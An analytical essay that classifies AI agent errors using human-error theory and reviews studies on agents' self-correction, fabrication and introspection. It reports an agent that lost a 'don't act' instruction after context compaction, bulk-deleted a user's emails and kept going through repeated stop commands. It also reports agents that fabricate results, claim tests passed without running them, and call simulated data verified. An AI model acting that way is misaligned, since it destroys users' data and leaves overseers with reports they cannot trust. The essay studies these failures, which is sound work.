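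However, the same model produces both the plan and the action. If engineers train it by rewarding agreement between the two, *PACT* points out that agreement can also rise because the model adapts its plan to justify a wrong action. The agent would then make as many errors as before, but they would look like mistakes instead of slips. Some actions also have no written plan, or have one too vague to check them against, such as "fill in the form".

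The user's instruction is a good standard for judging whether something went wrong, but a poor one for telling slips from mistakes. The pilot who misheard his altitude made a mistake, but judged against the controller's instruction, he failed to do what he was told. If we treat the user's instruction as the agent's intention, all of the agent's planning counts as execution, and only the user can make mistakes.

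The third candidate is an internal state. As a model processes its context, it computes many numbers, called activations, and uses them to calculate a probability for each possible next token. If some pattern in the activations determined the model's next action before the model wrote anything about it, that pattern would be the closest match to a human intention, which people don't always put into words either. But researchers would have to find the pattern and show that it guides the action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents' failures into "cognitive errors", which it defines as an analytic category for observable flaws that implies no human-like mental state.

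Timing is also a problem. The model computes every action from its activations, so a state measured late enough will nearly always match the action. The two can still differ because the software that runs the model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gave "4" a probability of 98 per cent and the software happened to pick "40", that would be about as close as a language model can get to a slip of the finger.

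Suppose an agent orders 40 kg of coffee when the office manager asked for 4 kg. Relative to the plan written in its reasoning, the error is a slip if the agent wrote "order 4 kg" and a mistake if it wrote "order 40 kg". Relative to the manager's instruction, both are failures of execution. But if the agent wrote 4 when its activations already encoded 40 as the amount to order, perhaps because of an old invoice in the context, then the order matched its internal state and the written plan deviated from it.

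### A departure city in the address bar

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent using the airline Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure city field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA", Seattle's airport code, into the bar. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened Delta's website at step 8 to resume the search.

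If the agent's reasoning named the departure field, clicking the address bar counts as a slip relative to that written plan. But the model may have located the departure field correctly and then generated a click in the wrong place, or it may have taken the address bar for the departure field and clicked where it was aiming. The second case is closer to a mistake, because the action went as intended but the belief behind it was false. The reasoning could read "click the departure field" in both cases, so only the model's internal state would distinguish them.

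Typing "SEA" in step 4 would have been right if the departure field had been selected. Step 3 may have been a slip, but in step 4 the agent correctly carried out a plan based on a false belief. Someone who classifies each step separately would count a slip and a mistake, while someone who classifies the whole episode would count one slip.

### An action that contradicts the reasoning

*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini that had to set a file's permissions. The setting 777 lets every user read, change and run the file, while 700 restricts it to the owner. The agent reasoned that 777 was insecure and 700 was safer, but then set 777. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies such failures as "action mismatch", in which the agent selects an action that contradicts its reasoning.

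The human parallel would be someone who put the chain on the door while thinking that this was not what they wanted. But the agent may only have judged 700 to be safer, without planning to set it. *Just Do It!?* describes such agents as proceeding with the original unsafe goal, which suggests that the task had asked for 777. If so, the agent did what the user told it to do and made no error of execution by that standard. In a person, we might not call this an error at all. *OntoPret* (2025), which borrows Reason's scheme to help machines interpret human behaviour, lists intentional *violations*, such as deliberate shortcuts, separately from slips, lapses and mistakes.

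A mismatch between reasoning and action can also be a late symptom of another error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure back to its earliest fault. The model labelled 43 of the runs with "reasoning-action mismatch". Of those, 18 failures had begun with a wrong decision and 15 with something an agent had made up. The exact counts are uncertain, because Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far human annotators would agree with the labels, but most of the 43 were probably not slips.

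### An instruction lost in a summary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary, and Yue says the agent lost her instruction when this happened. It started deleting emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

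Yue herself said that compaction caused the deletions, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to her. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on the case. At first, the agent obeyed an instruction not to act until told to. Compaction then dropped the instruction and restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but incomplete. She sent "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent was already deleting, so a summary written earlier cannot have removed those messages. Perhaps the harness held them until the model had finished its current work.

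The loss is a lapse when judged against the user's instruction, because the agent had the instruction but no longer had it when it mattered, and a mistake when judged against the written plan. In the experiment, the plan after compaction was to delete promotional emails, and the agent carried it out.

The resemblance to human forgetting is also limited. A person who has forgotten an intention may still sense that something is due, and a reminder can bring it back. If the summary omits the instruction and no file contains it, the agent can't recover it from a reminder, so somebody has to state it again.

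*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) finds that in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. The user may not notice from the result that anything went wrong, because an agent that loses "don't touch the payment code" can still deliver a program that does everything the user asked for, whereas losing part of a description may leave an obvious gap in the program.

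### A wrong plan carried out well

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` on a Linux computer. It began its first command with `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and got an error message saying that `sudo` could not be found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder there. It created the folder in its home directory instead, set the owner, group and access rules, and ran a command to verify them. They were all set, but the folder was in the wrong place.

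The agent already had the information it needed. Its home directory was the administrator account's, so it had administrator rights and did not need `sudo`. Its second attempt had also joined two commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The first command created `/srv/shared` without `sudo`, and the second used `sudo` to create a user group. The error about `sudo` came from the second command, which implies that the folder the agent believed it could not create already existed.

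This is the clearest mistake of the four cases. The agent checked its result against the wrong plan, as the pilot did with the altimeter, so the check passed. Only the user's instruction, which named the location, conflicted with what the agent had done.

| Case | Judged by the written plan | Judged by the user's instruction | Judged by an internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SEA" in the address bar | Slip, if the reasoning named the departure field | Failure of execution | Slip or mistake, depending on where the model located the field |
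| 777 after reasoning that 700 is safer | Slip, if the reasoning amounted to a plan | No failure of execution, if the task asked for 777 | Unknown |
| Emails deleted after compaction | Mistake | Lapse | Probably a mistake, since nothing of the instruction remains |
| Folder in the wrong place | Mistake | Failure of execution | Mistake, if the reasoning reflects the state |

The written plan is the most workable standard for comparing agents with people, because it is the only one of the three that both separates slips from mistakes and appears in the trace. Researchers still need the user's instruction to tell that something went wrong and to recognise a lapse. They should treat any slip they find this way as provisional, because the written plan may not have produced the action.

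### Invented facts and placeholders

Some common agent errors do not fit any of the human classes well. In 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the earliest fault was a fabrication. The agent made up a fact, reported the result of a search or check it had never performed, or passed a tool a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` instead of a real access key. Sometimes the tool then reported success. In one run, an agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

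Suppose an agent writes "all tests pass" without having run any tests. This is a slip only if the agent was trying to write something else. It is a lapse if the agent had planned to run the tests and the plan dropped out of the context, and a mistake if the agent reasoned its way to a false belief that the tests had passed. Often there is no sign of such a plan or such reasoning. When a person does this, we ask whether they were lying, bluffing or confused, and the answer depends on what they knew and intended. For an agent, that raises the problem of choosing a candidate again.

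Placeholders are a little easier to explain, because manuals and example programs are full of them and a model trained on such text will tend to produce them where a key should go. A person who leaves a placeholder in a finished document has usually forgotten to replace it, which is a lapse, but an agent may never have planned to replace it.

Researchers have classified fabrication by agents in different ways. Wang and colleagues give it its own category. *TRAIL* (2025), a classification of errors in agent traces, places invented tool outputs under reasoning errors, separate from planning and system execution errors. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,746 wrong steps by a small model working in a command line. The most frequent type was "Makes false claims about tests", which they class as a kind of verification error.

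Fabrication can come at the end of a failure as well as the beginning. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success on fake evidence in 26 per cent of failed runs, and that 84 per cent of this fabrication began at or after the point where the run was beyond recovery. Wang and colleagues looked only for the fault that started each failure, so the two studies counted different things. Fabrication at either point makes detection harder, because the invented result sits in the context alongside real ones, and a later step that checks its work against the context will find that it agrees.

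### Whether agents catch more slips than mistakes

No published study appears to have counted an agent's slips and mistakes across a full set of successful and failed runs, and how many of each type of error the agent noticed. A few studies come close enough to be informative.

*Failure as a Process* is the largest of these. Zhao and colleagues analysed 1,794 agent runs on 89 command-line tasks, such as setting up software or repairing a program. The runs combined seven models with three harnesses, and 1,184 failed. All seven models date from 2025, so current agents may behave differently. For each failed run, a model drafted the annotations and two people reviewed the whole trace. The annotations marked the error that determined the failure (the *decisive error*), the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble.

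In a typical failed run of 27 steps, the agent made the decisive error at step 7, could no longer recover by about step 12, and showed the first visible sign of the error at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried to move into the folder that held its project. The command failed without any output, which the agent took to mean that it had worked. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder and got no sign of the mistake until step 23, when it received a message that there was no project there.

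Zhao and colleagues classified the decisive errors by cause:

- False premises, in which the agent acted on an unverified assumption, accounted for 30.7 per cent, and gaps in knowledge for 24.0 per cent. Most of these would be mistakes.
- Neglected requirements, which the agent ignored or forgot, accounted for 14.9 per cent. Some of these resemble lapses.
- Failures to execute a reasonable strategy correctly accounted for 8.8 per cent. This is the nearest category to slips, although it also includes things the agent was unable to do.

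These figures cover only the errors that made runs fail. Like pilots' incident reports, they leave out errors that somebody corrected in time, so they do not show that agents catch their slips and miss their mistakes. The share of slips could be small because agents catch most of them or because agents make few to begin with. Zhao and colleagues found that 71 per cent of successful runs also contained at least one error that the agent recovered from, but they do not divide those errors by cause.

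They do report detection by type of error for an outside observer, a separate model that was given the first part of each of 600 runs and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. When the observer knew only the name of the task, it recognised 38 per cent of failures caused by the environment, such as a blocked connection, 15 per cent of those caused by false premises, 12 per cent of those caused by capability gaps and 3 per cent of those caused by ignored requirements. When it also knew what the task required, the last three figures rose to 32, 30 and 22 per cent, while the figure for environmental failures rose only to 42. This fits the argument from intention, since an observer can't recognise a departure from a standard it doesn't have. But it is weak evidence about the agents themselves, which had the requirements from the start and failed anyway.

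In 24 per cent of the failed runs, the agent detected an error but identified the wrong cause, then spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem.

Duan and colleagues recorded 1,403 errors by agents using browsers and office software, and noted whether the agent visibly recognised each one. They did not compare slips with mistakes, but they found that recovery varied with the type of error. Agents that had already recovered from one error in a run recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, such as typing in the wrong field again, and from 47.5 per cent of those of a different type. Experience within the run may explain this, or some types of error may be both easy to repeat and easy to fix.

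*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of people and agents. Both played ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The people thought aloud as they played, and the agents' recorded reasoning served the same purpose. Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of error: an input that differed from the intended one, an attempt that did not achieve its goal, and a settled but false belief about the rules. The first corresponds to slips and the other two roughly to mistakes.

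| Kind of error | Corrected by people | Corrected by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Input differed from the intended one | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Attempt did not achieve its goal | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| False belief about the rules | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |

The people corrected slips most often and false beliefs least often, which is the familiar order. The agents corrected six out of seven slips, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42 per cent to over 99 per cent, so agents could be much better or much worse at correcting slips than mistakes. The difference between the two kinds of mistake is better supported, and it is similar in people and agents.

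All these figures also come from successful runs. A player who never corrected an important false belief probably never finished the game, and so is not in the data. This inflates the rates for mistakes more than those for slips, because a misplaced click is less likely to keep a player from finishing. Liu and colleagues add that agents state their beliefs explicitly in notes and code, which makes false beliefs and their correction easier to spot in agents than in people.

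The most telling result may be that people made only 136 slips in 136,876 actions, or about one in a thousand. They often slipped by missing a target on the screen. One participant clicked just outside a control, saw that nothing happened and adjusted. An agent that specifies its moves in text doesn't move a hand to a target, so it may have fewer opportunities to slip. If that holds outside these games, the errors agents leave uncorrected would be mostly mistakes, even if agents caught mistakes at least as well as people do.

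## Catching an error from the action itself

An agent that acts by writing text can't press the wrong key, but it can still write a different word from the one it was about to write. People often notice this kind of error without waiting for a result, and typists are the standard example.

### Typing without looking at the screen

A typist can catch a wrong keystroke by comparing how it feels with their plan for the word, which already specifies the next letter. Blavier and colleagues cite Rabbitt's 1978 claim that people can even detect typing errors before they commit them. That would require detecting the error from the first moments of the movement.

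The screen normally shows what a typist typed, so a typist who stops to fix a letter may have felt the error or read it. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated these two possibilities in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). As skilled typists worked, a computer corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some of the words they had typed correctly.

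The typists reported what they saw on the screen, taking credit for words the computer had corrected and blame for errors it had inserted. But they slowed down only after errors they had typed themselves, even when the computer had hidden those errors.

Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two processes for detecting errors, one sensitive to keystrokes (action-based, in Sellen's terms) and the other to the appearance of the screen (outcome-based). The result poses a problem for Sellen's diary study, which relied on people's own accounts of how they noticed their errors, because a typist in this experiment could react to an error and then sincerely deny having made it.

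### Errors that stop halfway

People stop some errors even earlier. In an error sketch, the muscle for the wrong response contracts slightly, but the person presses the correct button. Blavier and colleagues report that these contractions tended to occur when distracting items in the display conflicted with the target, and that the correct response then took longer. This delay is more consistent with the person correcting an error than with a random twitch. If there are ten sketches for every completed error, people stop about 91 per cent of the wrong responses they begin.

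Electrodes on the scalp also pick up a wave of brain activity when people press the wrong button in these experiments. Researchers call it the *error-related negativity*, and at first they thought it marked error detection, because it seemed absent after correct responses. Later experiments found it with error sketches, with correct but late responses (where it was smaller), and sometimes with ordinary correct responses. Blavier and colleagues therefore interpret it as a sign of low-level monitoring of how a response is going. It shrinks when experimenters ask for speed over accuracy, perhaps because the monitoring becomes less strict.

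A second wave, the *error positivity*, follows completed errors but not correct responses or errors that were started but not completed. This makes it a better candidate than the first wave for a sign that the person has realised they made an error. The two waves suggest that a person's brain can register that a response is going badly without the person noticing an error.

### What a language model has while it writes

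In the earlier coffee order, the model gives "4" a probability of 98 per cent. Suppose "40" has the remaining 2 per cent. The model computes these probabilities in stages called layers, each of which updates the activations.

The software chooses randomly between the two outside the model, and the model gets no separate signal about the choice. The software adds the chosen token to the context and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. In that run, the model can use the chosen token and the activations from earlier positions, which the software normally keeps in memory. Those activations still contain much of what made "4" so probable.

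Random choice can produce slips even if the model is nearly always right. Suppose the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a wrong token at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one such slip in 1,000 tokens is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Over 10,000 tokens, which is not much for a long agent run, the chance exceeds 99.99 per cent.

The 0.1 per cent is only for illustration. Many improbable tokens are harmless, such as "large" where "big" was more likely, and engineers can make improbable tokens rarer by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the only alternative to the right token had a probability of 0.1 per cent, its probability falls to about 0.0001 per cent, and the chance of picking it at least once in 1,000 tokens falls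 to about 0.1 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so this kind of slip disappears. The agent can still write a wrong amount, but only if the model gave that amount the highest probability.

A model can't partly produce a token, so nothing at the token level closely matches an error sketch. A closer parallel is an agent that writes "order 40 kg" in its reasoning, continues with "wait, the request was for 4", and then places the correct order. The harness does nothing until the model has completed a tool call, so the error has no effect outside the text, just as a person who stops at an error sketch never presses the wrong button. The agent has less chance to correct itself within the tool call, because the format usually leaves no room for a correction.

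### Surprise at the last token

After the software picks "40", the model could in principle detect that this was not the expected token. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a signal, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from 2024.

They measured the *surprise* of a token as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the coffee example, "4" has a surprise of 0.02 and "40" a surprise of 3.9. The *entropy* is the average surprise expected at a given step, and it is higher when the model spreads its probabilities more evenly. Here it is about 0.1, so "40" is about forty times as surprising as the average token at this step.

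Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added a single token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured the entropy of the model's next prediction. The relationship was roughly linear:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

H is the entropy before the added token, S is that token's surprise, and ΔH is the resulting change in entropy. The slope *a* was similar for chats and ordinary web text, and also in the model before *post-training*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A token that was more surprising than expected made the model less certain about what came next. The constant β was close to zero except in chats with the post-trained model, where it was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

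They also found patterns in the activations that tracked the surprise of the latest token. When they pushed the activations towards the patterns for high surprise, the entropy of the output rose, which is evidence that the signal affects what the model does. Other patterns tracked entropy just as clearly, but pushing the activations along them hardly changed the output. This is a reason for caution about the many studies that train a classifier to read confidence or truthfulness from a model's activations, because the classifier may detect a sign of error that has no effect on what the model writes.

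The rise in entropy resembles the typists' slowing down, since both are changes in behaviour that follow an unexpected action and need no report. It also has a similar weakness to the error-related negativity, because an improbable action is not necessarily wrong. In one test context, the most likely next word was "were", but the much more surprising "built" also made sense.

A confidently chosen error, however, produces hardly any surprise. If an old invoice in the context had led the model to give "40" a probability of 98 per cent, "40" would have been the expected output. Surprise can therefore expose a slip in sampling but not a mistake. Sellen described the same limit on internal feedback in people.

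It is unclear whether surprise helps agents in practice. Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts, and they note that agents' own text alternates with large amounts of text from tools and files. They did not test how the surprise signal behaves in that setting, or whether it leads a model to correct anything.

### Words placed in the model's mouth

In Sellen's action-based detection, a person must compare the action with what they meant to do. Researchers can test whether a model makes this comparison by inserting a word it did not choose into its reply and then changing its internal record of what it was about to say.

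Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested several Claude models made by Anthropic, the AI company where he works. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually answered that it was an accident.

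A model could reach this answer by working out from the text what it would probably have said, or by using its activations from before the reply, which already contained a prediction. To test which it did, Lindsey took a pattern of activations that represents "bread" and added it to the activations at the earlier sentence, a technique called *concept injection*. The visible text did not change, so a model relying only on the text should have given the same answer. Instead, the model said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

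Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and ran several controls. Injecting an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone cannot explain the result. Injecting "bread" after the forced reply, when the model was asked whether it was an accident, did not have the effect either. He also checked that the model could still copy the original sentence, which makes it unlikely that the injection had overwritten what the model read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, and weaker in most of the other models.

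This is fairly good evidence that some models check a word against an earlier internal state when someone asks about it. That state may not count as an intention, since the injected pattern may carry meanings besides that of the word.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama and learned more about when it happens. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then started its reply with "Haggis is". When later asked whether someone else had written the start of its reply, the model usually answered correctly. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from "Describe haggis", a request that matched the reply. Before the replacement, the probability that the model would report an inserted beginning was between 56 and 99 per cent across five topics. Afterwards, it fell below 1 per cent in four topics and to 16 per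 cent in the fifth.

The reverse manipulation also worked. After the model freely chose a food and wrote about it, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored activations with those for haggis. In all eight topics, they could get the model to report falsely that someone had inserted its opening words.

Either replacement changed the verdict even when it was made after the model had finished its reply, just before the verdict. So the model must have compared the request and the reply at that late point. The comparison did not depend on the surprise signal. Transferring only the part of the change that lay in the patterns for surprise and entropy left the verdict the same, while transferring the rest reproduced the full effect.

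Llama therefore resembles Logan and Crump's typists in having two separate processes, one that changes later behaviour automatically and another that determines the report. However, the comparison behind the report runs only when a verdict is due, which limits its use for catching errors. When an agent works alone, nobody asks whether it meant to write "40", so the comparison will miss the error unless the agent's developers build that question into the harness.

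Even when someone asks a model whether it wrote a piece of text, its answer is unreliable. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that models only partly distinguish inserted text from their own, and that they rely on differences in style and formatting to do so.

### Replications and a rival explanation

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 concerns another of Lindsey's experiments. He told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activations, then injected one on some trials and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings, with practically no false alarms. They often did so before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases they could not have inferred it from their own text. If a model can do this, it has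 some way to notice that its processing has gone wrong without reading its output.

Others have found a weaker form of the effect in openly available models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports evidence of detection beyond what its controls explain, though the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. According to a summary of that work in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models could detect that something was abnormal but often made up what it was.

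In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected more than it reported. The model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept. Its middle layers contained a clear sign of the injection, but the sign faded in the last layers, before it could affect the reply. Giving the model a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document contained no information about the particular injection, so the large increase suggests that the model already had the information and didn't use it.

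Small models can sometimes also identify where the disturbance was. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to pick the affected position from ten candidates, and all did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The models rarely picked that position when the researchers instead wrote the concept word there and injected nothing, so they were not just looking for an odd word in the text.

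Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that any of this amounts to self-monitoring. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual only on the trials where someone has tampered with its activations, so a model that reacts to anything unusual would pass the test. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two.

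Their objection is strong against the claim that these models know about their own internal states, but weaker against the claim that they can catch errors. A typist who senses that a keystroke went wrong may have only a signal that something is off, and the error-related negativity seems to be about that crude. Such a general signal cannot identify the source of the problem, however. An agent could end up in an unusual state after reading a garbled file or after writing "40" by accident, and most of what an agent reads is not its own output.

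A general alarm also doesn't fully explain the experiment with "bread", where the injection had an effect only if it matched the forced word. A model could produce that result by checking how well the word fits everything before it, including earlier activations. Such a check would catch the error, but Singh and colleagues would not count it as introspection, because it doesn't require the model to represent its own state.

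### The same error in two places

None of these experiments tested whether a model corrects its own text without a prompt to examine itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by giving models the same error in two places. The error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the published example, the model corrected the user at some length, but when the error was in its own reply, it stopped writing without correcting it.

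Tsui defines a model's *blind spot* as the proportion of its correct final answers that are lost when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. One model reached the right answer in 91 per cent of cases when the error was in the user's message and 46 per cent when it was in its own reply, so its blind spot was 49 per cent. The average blind spot for 14 open models not specially trained to reason was 64.5 per cent. The errors included wrong answers to trivial questions and real errors from language models' solutions to mathematical problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

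Many of these inserted errors, particularly the trivial ones, should be ideal for action-based detection. A model that has just read "what is 1 + 1" gives "2" a very high probability, so "3" must be very unexpected. The answer is also easy to check, yet the models often did nothing about the error.

The reason seems to be that their training had not connected noticing an error with correcting it. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent on average, although "Wait" does not indicate what is wrong. Tsui also counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in collections of training examples. In five common collections for ordinary assistants, the typical example contained none. In two large collections generated by reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.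 Training an ordinary model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent, and the improvement showed up in mathematics although over 98 per cent of the examples were about other subjects.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own text. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, reached the right answer after its own error in 57 per cent of cases, and in 90 per cent when "Wait" was added. DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, did so in 91 per cent. Developers now commonly build agents on reasoning models, so the 64.5 per cent figure is a poor guide to how current agents behave.

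The comparison between the two places is also hard to interpret, because the models may have been reacting to where the error appeared and not to whose it was. A user's message calls for a response, whereas a finished sentence in the model's own reply can be the end of that reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two explanations. Also, the score counts correct final answers, so a model that registered the error but wrote nothing about it would score the same as one that never registered it.

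Tsui found a pattern in the activations of two small models that distinguished an error in the user's message from one in the model's own text. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for errors in the user's message made the models correct their own text more often. The word "Wait" hardly changed the activations along that pattern, so it appears to work in some other way.

The results are less encouraging for errors that models had made themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them to the models again as the user's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. They could have caught at least that many the first time, and they may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the others. Still, we would expect this contrast with inserted errors if most errors that survive in a model's text are mistakes, because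 the model that wrote them would accept them as plausible wherever they appeared.

### Rereading with the prediction still at hand

Logan and Crump's typists had information about their keystrokes that did not come from the screen, but a language model has only the text in its context. If the software picks "40" by an unlucky draw, or a researcher replaces "4" with "40", the model receives the same context and computes the same activations from it. It therefore cannot tell its own slip from somebody else's tampering, whereas the typists' fingers responded differently to the two.

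This also means that experiments can reasonably use forced words in place of sampling slips, because the two are the same to the model. But forced words are a poor substitute for the errors a model tends to make.

On the other hand, a model can recover more from rereading than a person can. A person who rereads an old letter has often lost track of what they were going to write. A model's activations at each point depend only on its parameters and the text up to that point. Even if the software discards them, running the same model over the same text restores them, apart from small rounding differences. This also restores the model's prediction of what should come next. A different model reading the text would form its own prediction.

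A person can either remember an intention or reconstruct it, and only remembering gives them more than an outside reader has. In a model the two processes largely coincide, and Lindsey could separate them only by injecting something into the activations that was not in the text. The model also loses its advantage over an outside reader if compaction replaces the passage with a summary, because it can then no longer recover what it had been about to write at that point.

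Whether this counts as action-based detection depends on which half of Sellen's definition we emphasise. At least some models can compare the action with a prior plan or intention, at least when someone asks them to, but they lack the separate sense of having acted. "Fast rereading against a recoverable prediction" is a clumsy but more accurate name, and it explains why the route works best for slips and hardly at all for mistakes. Tsui's results show that this route can lead reasoning models to correct an error without being asked, but those results come from written answers to questions, where the model can keep writing for as long as it needs.

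An agent has less opportunity to correct an error once it starts to act. It can correct "40" freely in its reasoning, but if the wrong number first appears in the tool call, the harness runs the call as soon as it is complete. By the time the model can comment, the supplier's reply is already in the context.

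## Rechecking one's own work without new information

An agent can also review its work after finishing it, as a student does with ten minutes left in an exam. This is an *unaided review* if the worker gets no feedback from the world and no second party is involved. Work counts as finished once the worker has settled on an answer, even if nobody else has seen it. The closest equivalent in research on people is Allwood's standard check, in which a person looks over the work without any particular suspicion of an error.

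In an unaided review, the reviewer searches for errors by comparing the work with what they already know. This differs from noticing an error in the act, which takes no search, and from outcome-based detection, which relies on a new fact from the world. An agent that rereads a program it wrote is doing an unaided review, but one that runs the program is not, because the computer may return something the agent did not expect. Opening a saved file is a borderline case, since the agent learns nothing if the file contains what it wrote but learns something new if the file is missing.

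A copy of the same model with an empty context counts here as the same worker because it has the same parameters. Review by a different model counts as error detection by another worker.

AI researchers usually call unaided review *intrinsic self-correction*. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a model's attempt to correct its first response using only its own abilities. The term covers both detecting an error and correcting it, and a model can fail at either step.

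### The argument from shared knowledge

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer in the first place. The question points to a general argument that unaided review cannot catch mistakes:

1. A reviewer can recognise a mistake only by comparing the work with something they know or believe.
2. In an unaided review, they know and believe only what they did when they produced the work.
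3. That knowledge led them to the mistake, so it will also lead them to approve it.

A junior doctor who doesn't know that patients with kidney trouble need a different dose can reread a prescription ten times without seeing anything wrong. A doctor who knows the right dose but wrote 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 may well spot the slip. So the argument that rechecking doesn't help without new information applies only to mistakes that come from missing knowledge.

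*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives a formal lower limit on the error rate when reviewers share a blind spot. They get no signal from errors inside it, so the error rate cannot fall below the original rate multiplied by the share of errors in the blind spot. If 20 per cent of an agent's claims are wrong and 30 per cent of those errors lie in the blind spot, at least 6 per cent of its claims will still be wrong, however often those reviewers check them.

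The best evidence for the argument comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers.

The models might have been lenient with all answers, so Jin and colleagues also had each one judge the other models' wrong answers, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own. A model that accepted half of the others' errors would then accept roughly 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

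Seeing its earlier answer may also sway a model. But when the researchers hid that answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0 per cent of cases.

Even so, the models had not used everything they could see. In another test, the researchers took cases where a model's second solution disagreed with an answer it had accepted, and reduced the disagreement to a small question about the image, such as whether a shadow lies in the left or the right lung. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either solution. This procedure withdrew approval from 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, and from 12.1 per cent of the right ones.

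The second premise is therefore true of everything a worker knows, but not of what they use at a given moment. The agent that created a shared folder in the wrong place had the right location in its instructions. It could have caught the mistake without new information by checking the folder's location against those instructions.

### When checking is easier than producing

The third premise fails when the worker's knowledge is sound but a difficult search leads to a mistake. Someone who cannot solve a Sudoku can still see that their attempt has two sevens in one row. Solving and checking the puzzle take the same knowledge of the rules, but solving it requires searching through many combinations, while checking it requires looking at only one.

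According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), anyone who can check answers can in principle produce them by proposing candidates until one passes. The gap between the two abilities is therefore the amount of search needed. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to distinguish right responses from wrong ones without becoming much more likely to produce right ones.

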